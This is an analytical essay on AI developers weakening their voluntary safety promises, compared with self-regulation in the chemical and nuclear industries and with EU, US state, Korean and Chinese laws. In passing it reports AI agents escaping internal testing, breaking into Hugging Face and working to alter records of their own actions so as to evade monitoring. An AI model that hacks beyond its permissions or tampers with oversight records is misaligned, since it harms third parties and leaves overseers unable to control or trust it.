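Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also said that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous and that governments had acted slowly. It added that one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards, citing research by the think tank RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

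The last reason is a good one, because a promise protects nobody if the company can't keep it. The argument about competition is weaker, because Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. It also admitted in 2026 that it had not yet faced a situation where it would have to pause alone, so it gave up the promise before finding out how much keeping it would disadvantage the company.

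In return, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, though it does not treat the goals as binding. It also explained the change at length, which Stelling and colleagues recommend as an example for other companies. Outsiders now learn more about Anthropic's risks but have less assurance that it will stop if those risks become too great. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that breaking a promise harms a company even when it has a strong reason, because people will be slower to believe its next one.

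In its 2023 framework, OpenAI wrote that "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed", where "post-mitigation" means after the company has added safeguards. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents this as a response to changes in the industry and attaches conditions. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If several companies adopted such a clause, each could cite another's weaker safeguards as a reason to reduce its own.

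Fortune (2025) reported that, in the same update, OpenAI also stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The company planned to manage this danger through its rules for users and by monitoring how they used its models. Monitoring can catch abuse that a test would miss, but only after the model is available.

An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment" because it specified little about how much assurance OpenAI needs before release. Such vague wording makes it hard to prove that a company has broken a promise.

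**xAI.** Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced several firm promises with optional ones. It had promised to have outsiders test its safeguards, but in August it wrote only that it "may" give them more information. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately about certain dangers, but changed this to "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes.

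xAI also removed specific capability thresholds from its framework in August, a month after releasing Grok 4, which had exceeded some of them in hacking tests. The February document was a draft, and companies are entitled to revise drafts. But without an explanation, readers can't tell whether xAI had found a fault in the thresholds or simply didn't want to act on them.

The institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and that Meta had also retreated. They found that the developers all allowed themselves to apply their rules less strictly if competitors were not strict either. Google DeepMind has argued that one company's security measures protect society much less if others don't adopt them. This is true of some dangers, such as theft, because protecting one model achieves little if criminals can steal an equally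 capable one elsewhere. It is much less true of an accident inside a company's own systems, which that company can prevent whatever its rivals do.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the review panel, concluded that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The new wording doesn't quite support that claim, since OpenAI, for example, can't use its exception if doing so would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But Russell is right that these companies have given themselves more freedom to release a model without the safeguards they once required.

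### Promises that cost something

Companies have also kept promises that were expensive or time-consuming. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that its framework required for more dangerous models. It did this as a precaution, without being certain that its model had crossed the threshold. The company later called the costs reasonable. However, it kept the promise only partly, because it left its filters off for contractors for the next eleven months.

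Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, Anthropic had relaxed an earlier ban on military work, but it still refused to let its models power autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use, Anthropic refused and lost its contract. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that this was unlawful retaliation, according to a Verge report summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

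This is strong evidence that a company can keep to a stated limit when doing so is costly, but weaker evidence that the limit works. When journalists asked Amodei about a strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but maintained that the use did not violate the company's limits, because a human had made the final decision. If a company doesn't know how a customer used its model, outsiders have little reason to rely on its assurance that the customer followed the rules.

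OpenAI's decision to slow down a model that had reached its Critical threshold in August 2026 also counts as a kept promise, although it came soon after the Hugging Face incident. Meta at least gave something up for safety by delaying its Muse agent, even if no published promise required it to.

Other delays follow government requests and can be mistaken for self-restraint. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that the US government had requested the restriction so that it could assess the model. OpenAI cooperated, but the delay doesn't show what it would have done without the request.

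Nobody has a complete list of the promises that companies kept. If a company cancels a release to keep a promise, the public may never find out, while a company that breaks a promise about a public product is likely to attract attention. The known cases therefore show that voluntary promises sometimes influence expensive decisions, but not how often.

### Why two careful companies might both rush

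Anthropic and OpenAI both cited competition as a reason for weakening their promises. A hypothetical example shows why competition puts so much pressure on companies and what it would take to overcome that pressure.

Alder and Birch are two companies with new models almost ready. Each can delay for safety checks or release early. The first number in each cell is what Alder gains, and the second is what Birch gains:

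| | Birch delays | Birch releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder delays** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder releases early** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch delays, Alder gets 3 by delaying and 4 by releasing early. If Birch releases early, Alder gets 0 by delaying and 1 by releasing early. Alder therefore gets 1 more by releasing early, whatever Birch does. Birch faces the same choice, so both release early and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had delayed.

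A promise to delay makes no difference if breaking it is free. Suppose, however, that a company expects to pay a penalty *p* for releasing early. Its gain from doing so falls to 4 − *p* if the other company delays, and to 1 − *p* if it doesn't. Delay is better in both cases if

4 − *p* < 3 and 1 − *p* < 0

Both conditions mean that *p* must be greater than 1.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If inspectors catch only a quarter of early releases, 0.25 × fine must exceed 1, so the fine must be more than 4, which is more than everything the company gains by releasing early. If inspectors caught half of them, a fine above 2 would be enough. Better inspection can make up for a smaller fine, but no amount of inspection will be enough if the fine is 1 or less.

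The penalty could be lost customers or court-awarded damages instead of a fine. Zuckerberg says companies already face liability for such damages. The Future of Life Institute hopes that its grades will create enough reputational pressure to counteract competition. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey is already influencing discussions inside companies, and more than half of the companies now answer it. But in 2026 xAI for the first time failed to answer, and four companies that did answer had weakened their pause promises. Companies seem more willing to answer a survey to protect their reputations than to give up a competitive advantage.

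Defenders of voluntary promises can fairly object that real companies compete repeatedly. If Alder releases early today, Birch may do the same with every later model. Alder would gain 1 now and lose 2 each later time, so it should delay if it cares enough about the future. This reasoning fails if Birch can't tell that Alder skipped its checks. It also fails if Alder believes that whoever builds the next model first will stay ahead permanently, because later rounds would then matter little.

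Conditional promises like Anthropic's could also help. If Birch can see that Alder is about to release early and can respond in time, Alder will expect to get 1 rather than 4, so delay becomes the better choice. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they could support a slowdown, but only if competitors stop too and everyone can verify it. Each condition is reasonable for the company that sets it, but together they mean that no company has promised to act first. The companies also haven't agreed on who would verify a slowdown.

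The numbers in the example are made up. A company that cares about safety for its own sake, or fears an accident that would ruin it, might find delay worthwhile even without a penalty. The payoffs also leave out harm to everyone else, so a choice that suits both companies may still be bad for the public.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Other dangerous industries have tried to solve this problem partly by regulating themselves. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation. By the end of the decade, the industry's main US trade association required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management codes for safety and pollution.

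Members assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. In its early years the programme had no outside certification and no explicit penalties for companies that signed the codes and ignored them. The association could have expelled such a company, but it would then have lost a member and drawn attention to the problem.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared members of the programme with other chemical companies, using the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the government. The data covered 1987 to 1996. After allowing for differences such as factory size, the paper found that members were improving more slowly than non-members.

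Companies chose whether to join the association, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the researchers couldn't measure. King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to take part. These companies may have joined partly to benefit from the reputation of cleaner members, a risk with any voluntary pledge that doesn't expel companies for breaking it.

Later findings were more mixed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in 2013 that the programme increased members' pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants, but found in separate work that it reduced accidents. One plausible explanation is that an explosion harms a company's own plant and workers, while neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. If the same holds for AI, voluntary promises should work better against dangers to the developer, such as theft of its models, than against harm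 to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

The association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s, after the period King and Lenox studied. Their results are therefore evidence about promises without checks or penalties, and not necessarily about later versions of the programme.

### The nuclear industry's INPO

Within a year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, and every company joined.

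INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other operators, who watch people work and compare what they see with the industry's standards. INPO then gives the plant a rating and a private report. Political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because operators believed another serious accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry.

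The chief executives hear how plants compare at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant faces the disapproval of peers whose opinion matters. A poor rating can also raise a plant's premiums, because the industry's joint insurer takes INPO's ratings into account. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal regulator that can fine an operator or close a plant, backs up INPO.

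The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the regulator, the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the chairman and president soon left. Peer pressure was much more effective once the plant was losing money and could not restart without the NRC's permission.

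American nuclear plants became considerably more reliable over INPO's first two decades, and unplanned shutdowns fell sharply. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but its effect is hard to isolate because every operator belonged to it, leaving researchers without a comparison group like the one King and Lenox used, and because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Neither organisation prevented a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had corroded a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

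In both industries, companies began regulating themselves after a disaster hurt their shared reputation, so fear alone can't explain why INPO did better. INPO sent inspectors to see how plants worked, while the early Responsible Care programme relied on companies' reports on their own progress. Poor results also raised INPO members' insurance premiums and hurt their standing among their peers. If that failed, the NRC could close the plant. Chemical companies had to obey pollution laws, but no regulator would punish them for ignoring the programme's codes.

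The signatories of the Joint Commitment meet regularly, which creates a little peer pressure, but they have not agreed to rate one another or share their auditors' reports. AI companies would also find it harder to copy INPO. Most American electricity companies had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so an operator could let a colleague from another company inspect its plant without fear of losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly, so staff from an independent body would probably have to do the inspections. These inspectors would lack some of the influence that INPO's inspectors had as respected colleagues.

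INPO keeps its plant reports confidential because it wants operators to be frank about their mistakes. A similar body for AI that did the same could make companies better at checking themselves, but the public would still know little about the companies' systems.

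## Laws that require developers to explain and check their own systems

INPO was most effective when a regulator backed it up, and several governments have passed laws that could similarly support AI developers' own checks. Most of these laws leave testing to developers but let the state punish them for skipping it or lying about it. Some of the strictest duties had not taken effect by December 2026.

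### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It covers companies that sell AI in the EU, even if they have no office there (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the amended Act). Its main product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or scores people for credit. Before selling one, a company must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on training data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

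For most of the uses on the Act's list, the company does this check itself, through a procedure called internal control. A firm that sells CV-ranking software, for example, would compare its quality management system with the Act's requirements. It would then check its technical file to see whether the software meets each requirement, and confirm that the way it designed and monitors the software matches the file. It would then sign a declaration of conformity and put a CE mark on the product, without needing an outsider to read the file first.

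Of the systems on that list, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, may currently need an outside assessor, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. AI inside products like medical devices is subject to those products' own rules, which sometimes also require an outside assessor.

The company itself first decides whether these rules apply. If it concludes that a system on the list does only a minor task and poses no significant risk, it can treat the system as an ordinary product, provided it writes down its reasons and registers the system. The authorities can ask for these reasons at any time, but nobody has to approve them before the company sells the system.

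Legal force matters most after the sale, when national authorities can demand the technical file, order the company to fix or withdraw the product, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. Signatories of the Joint Commitment would break no rule by not keeping such a file.

Self-declaration has precedent in the EU, where makers of many toys and electrical goods already certify their own products. There are also probably too few qualified assessors to examine every hiring tool. But a toy maker can test its product against a detailed technical standard, while the standards for high-risk AI are late. This delay was one reason EU legislators postponed the rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. As of December 2026, no company had been required to complete one of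 these assessments.

### The right to an explanation

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The lender in the earlier example would have to tell its rejected applicant about the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The duty falls on the organisation that used the system, which may not be the company that built it.

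This right formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed until December 2027 the rules that classify systems as high-risk. So people probably cannot use the right before then.

An older right in EU data protection law covers fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who had been refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used and how, and that handing over a complicated formula does not count as an explanation. It added that explaining how different data would have changed the outcome could be enough.

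That standard is sensible, but it leaves some room for a flattering answer. The lender would have to disclose that it used the applicant's postcode, but it could mention the postcode in a list of data and emphasize only her income.

Neither right requires anyone to test whether the explanation matches how the system made its decision. A court could check this for a simple scoring formula, but with a language model, even the lender may not know. The Act requires the model's developer to give companies that build on the model information about its abilities and limits, but this information will rarely explain why the model rejected a particular applicant. Before the Act took effect, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warned about laws of this kind in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They argued that modern systems are hard to explain with existing methods, that experts disagree about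 which methods to use, and that requiring explanations may make a system less accurate.

### What the EU requires of frontier developers

A different part of the Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the Omnibus did not suspend them.

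With some exceptions for open models, every developer must keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of its training data. The summary describes broad sources rather than individual documents, but that is still more than OpenAI disclosed in the Astra card.

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test such a model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer does all of this work on its own model. The Act sets no numerical limit on how dangerous the model may be.

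Independent experts drafted a code of practice for the Commission in 2025 that fills in some of the detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They also agree to use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

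Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the Act's duties either way. A signatory can point to the code to show how it complies, while Meta, which did not sign, has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. The legal advantage of signing is modest. The European Union says in the Omnibus that such codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption that a signatory is complying with the Act.

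Developers send the reports to the AI Office, and the public usually doesn't see them. Keeping details of attacks and safeguards confidential is reasonable, but outsiders still can't check most of what a system card leaves out.

### The Commission's new powers

In the first year of the rules on general-purpose models, the European Commission could not fine developers for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model's source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information or giving misleading answers.

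The Omnibus gives the AI Office further powers over products that developers build on their own models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and ask staff for explanations on the spot. They can also order the company to give them access to the product and explain it. This is probably the clearest legal duty to explain that any frontier developer faces, because officials can compare the company's answers with its records.

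During an investigation, the company can offer commitments to resolve the AI Office's concerns, and the Office can make them binding. If the company then breaks a binding commitment, the Office can fine it for that alone. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine would be €600 million and the largest daily penalty about €2.7 million.

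The inspectors can enter premises only within the EU, and the largest American developers keep most of their staff and records in the United States. The AI Office can demand those records in writing, but it would learn more by questioning the engineers who were on call during an incident.

The first test of these powers concerns the summer's break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this in mid-October. 第一财经's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a Chinese news report, said that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the incidents. The Commission reportedly plans to open formal investigations as early as December. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December.

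Constantin (2026) explains in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so it can reasonably argue that the exemption applies.

The Commission can argue that the duty to reduce systemic risk includes risks from developing a model, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. It can also point out that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack and that OpenAI later released it. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase was meant for planned trials and is hard to apply to agents that escaped. If OpenAI's reading prevails, the EU's rules will be weakest during internal testing, when several of the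 worst accidents of 2026 happened.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models. The laws share most of their wording, and only California's was fully in force in December 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
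| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

As enacted, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, which have yearly revenue above $500 million.

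A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of models it uses internally. The legislature did not specify where any threshold should be or how good a safeguard must be. A company could also describe its approach to outside evaluators by stating that it uses none.

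The developer must also publish a report, which can be a system card, on each new frontier model by the day of release, summarizing its risk assessments and their results. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". The law would make this harder to repeat, because its definition depends on computing power and not on how the company describes the model. Google's excuse for not publishing a card with Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the model was experimental, might be stronger, because the law exempts releases made mainly to develop or evaluate a model.

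Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are confidential, but a public body at least learns about models that have not been launched and therefore have no system card.

The law's most useful addition may be the penalty for a company that breaks its own framework. California's attorney general could take a dispute like the one over OpenAI's misalignment safeguards to court, where a judge would decide what the framework's wording meant. The attorney general can also sue over a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

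The largest penalty for one violation, $1 million, is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company subject to it. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so an early release that raised its revenue by 2% for one day would bring in more than the penalty. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over documents, which may deter it more than the penalty.

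Earlier drafts of the law were stronger. One would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A later Assembly analysis lists the concessions that followed: legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

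That last change matters for accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" now involve death, injury or at least a billion dollars of damage, and the break-in apparently caused none of these. Another kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents worked on altering records of their own actions, so the state could argue that the incident qualifies, but the company first decides whether to report it.

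Employees who assess or manage these risks also gain some protection when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. Reports to outside evaluators are not covered, so an employee who told METR about a danger, as OpenAI's dismissed researchers may have thought they were entitled to do, would have to rely on other protections.

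New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law but gives the state more staff and more control over developers. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise large developers, who will pay its costs. The office can write detailed rules and add reporting requirements, so New York could respond to a new danger without passing another law. Developers also need the office's agreement to send their internal risk summaries less often than every three months. After discovering a reportable incident, a developer has three days to tell New York and 15 days to tell California.

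**Illinois.** On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must register with the state and protect whistleblowers from January 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

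The audit details here come from a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the final act. The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the company can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

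The company still chooses the auditor and pays the fee, as factories in Gujarat did before the trial there. Illinois prohibits either side from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Anthropic could use Accenture, its business partner, for this audit. The bill also doesn't provide for a second auditor to repeat any of the work, although such repeat checks were one of the more promising parts of the Gujarat experiment.

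Illinois audits will mainly check companies against standards the companies wrote themselves, as *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the same criticism of all three state laws, which don't guarantee that a safety framework is adequate. The criticism is right, but checking compliance is still useful. A company that has to follow its framework, and pay an outsider to confirm it, has more reason to write one that its engineers can follow, but also more reason to write one that is easy to meet.

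### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, for example in healthcare, hiring or lending, must have a plan for explaining, as far as is technically feasible, the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used in training. The feasibility limit is more realistic than requiring an explanation for every output, but it may reward a company for choosing a model that nobody can explain.

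Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct or stop a violation. Such an order would matter far more to a frontier developer than the largest fine, which is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

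China requires a security assessment before a company offers the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. It then files the results with the internet regulator, which runs its own checks before the service can launch. During inspections, the company must also explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works.

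China's technical standard for testing models is unusually specific. A company must sample at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company must also show that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit is a good idea that Western frameworks could copy, because it stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything.

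But China's standard largely concerns what a model may say, including about politics, so a chatbot could pass while being very good at hacking. A 90% pass mark also allows 100 bad answers in every 1,000, which would be far too many if each one gave usable instructions for making a weapon. China shows that a government can set a numerical pass mark for a developer's self-check and review the check before launch, but whether this makes people safer depends on what the government chose to measure.

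### How a promise can become enforceable

Existing law can also make a developer's voluntary promises enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. If a developer that has never hired an independent auditor tells customers that one checks its safety controls, the FTC could treat the claim as false advertising.

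For example, the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled in 2012 by agreeing to a binding order, which made its later privacy promises much riskier to break. The FTC later decided that Facebook had violated the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept the privacy committee described earlier. The process took most of a decade, and the largest penalty came only for the second offence because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception.

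In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena can force a company to produce records that no signatory of the Joint Commitment promised to disclose, though it doesn't establish that the company broke the law.

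The FTC can enforce a safety promise more easily if it is specific. A company that promises "robust internal controls" could defend almost any controls as robust. A promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 is much easier to check. Even then, the FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to customers, whereas California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk has no such requirement.

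Enforcing promises in this way gives companies a reason to keep them, but also to make fewer. A lawyer might prefer the later version of xAI's framework, which replaced several firm commitments with statements about what the company "may" do. A law that requires a safety framework partly solves this problem, because a company can't avoid the risk of enforcement by publishing nothing.

### Whether liability is enough

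Mark Zuckerberg has argued that companies already face "significant liability", which suggests that none of these laws is needed. If a developer expects to pay for the harm it causes, it should take the right precautions without being told to. Liability also has an advantage over regulation because it gives companies a reason to prevent dangers that no legislator has thought of.

In an early test, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face incident on 29 September 2026, the day of the White House signing. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI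 calls the suit "completely without merit".

Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", so OpenAI can't simply blame its agents. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes one group's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

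The computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, and LASST still has to prove that OpenAI did so. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control without proper safeguards. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reaching the internet in May, but the company apparently learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only after the attack was over. Knowing about the internet access may not count as knowing about the attack. A court may also ask why LASST is suing, since the agents broke into somebody else's computers.

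Suppose a developer could delay a release for safety work at a cost of $100 million, and that the delay would cut the chance of a $50 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The delay prevents an expected loss of

0.5% × $50 billion = $250 million

so it is clearly worthwhile for society. It is worthwhile for the company only if it expects to pay at least 40% of the damage, because 40% of $250 million is $100 million.

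If the company would go bankrupt after paying $15 billion, the delay has an expected saving of only 0.5% × $15 billion = $75 million, so the company releases the model early. If the victims also have only a 50% chance of winning in court, the expected saving falls to $37.5 million. The same company would decide correctly about an easily traced $5 million accident, because it could pay the damages in full.

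Liability gives developers a decent incentive to prevent ordinary harm but a poor one to prevent catastrophe. The largest developers could pay for most accidents, but a pandemic could cost more than any company is worth. Victims may also be unable to show which model helped an attacker. Courts award damages years after an accident, too late to prevent it.

Liability can also discourage developers from explaining their systems fully. An engineer who writes "this safeguard may fail" in a safety case creates evidence for a future plaintiff, so the company's lawyers may want a vaguer sentence. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, instead encourage disclosure. They treat software as a product, let courts order a company to disclose evidence, and allow a court to presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. Only individuals can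 claim under these rules, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

The American state laws do little to help victims sue developers. California's SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, and New York and Illinois both rule out private lawsuits for violations of their acts. A victim could still sue under ordinary law, and might use a company's failure to follow its own safety framework as evidence that it was careless.

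### One developer under each set of rules

Cedar is a hypothetical American developer with yearly revenue of $2 billion. Its safety framework bars the sale of a model with dangerous hacking skills until a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests. In December 2026 the filter for its new model blocks only 94%, so it lets through six times as many as the framework allows. Cedar releases the model worldwide anyway and writes in the system card that it followed its framework. Nobody has yet used the model to cause harm.

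| Rules | What could happen to Cedar |
|---|---|
| Joint Commitment, if Cedar had signed | Its board committee could demand a repair. No outsider could compel one. |
| California | The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for breaking the framework and up to $1 million for the false statement. |
| New York and Illinois | Nothing yet. From 2028 an Illinois auditor should report the breach, perhaps months after the release. |
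| European Union | The Commission could test the model, order better safeguards, restrict or recall the model, and fine Cedar up to about $60 million. |
| South Korea | The ministry could investigate and order a correction, with a small fine if Cedar refused. |
| China | The regulator could refuse to let Cedar offer the model to the public there, but its standard test might not detect the problem. |
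| FTC | It could investigate the false statement and seek a binding order, with penalties if Cedar broke the order later. |
| Private lawsuits | Victims could claim damages once there were any victims. |

All of these depend on somebody finding out. Cedar's 94% figure is in its internal test results, and California has no auditor or inspector who would routinely see them. An employee could tell the attorney general and be legally protected. The AI Office could ask for the results, and Cedar would risk a separate fine if it lied.

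Cedar could also have lowered its requirement from 99% to 90% the day before the release. In California, it would then have followed its framework and had 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The change would have helped it less in the EU, where the duty to reduce systemic risk doesn't depend on the number Cedar picked. But the Commission would still have had to show that 94% was too low, and it has no official number to compare it with.

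## Who should set the standard and be able to stop a release

Cedar could lower its filter requirement the day before a release because it had written the requirement itself. If somebody else had set the requirement and could hold back the model, Cedar would have had to fix the filter. Several leading developers now want an outside body to take on at least part of the work of setting requirements and stopping releases, but they disagree about which body and how much power it should have.

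### Four arrangements

The table compares self-regulation with three alternatives. Each alternative is assumed to be required by law, since a company could otherwise opt out.

| | Each company alone | Industry-run standards body | Licensed private auditors | Government regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The company | The body's board, subject to a public agency's approval | An expert group that the government sets up | The agency, within the limits of the law |
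| Who tests | The company's staff and any outsiders it invites | The body's staff | An auditor with a public licence | The agency's staff, or laboratories it appoints |
| Who sees the results | The company and anyone it chooses to tell | The body and the agency that supervises it | The company, the auditor and the licensing authority | The agency, and the public where the law requires it |
| Who can stop a release | The company's executives or directors | The body, or the agency if the body fails to act | The auditor, by withholding approval | The agency |
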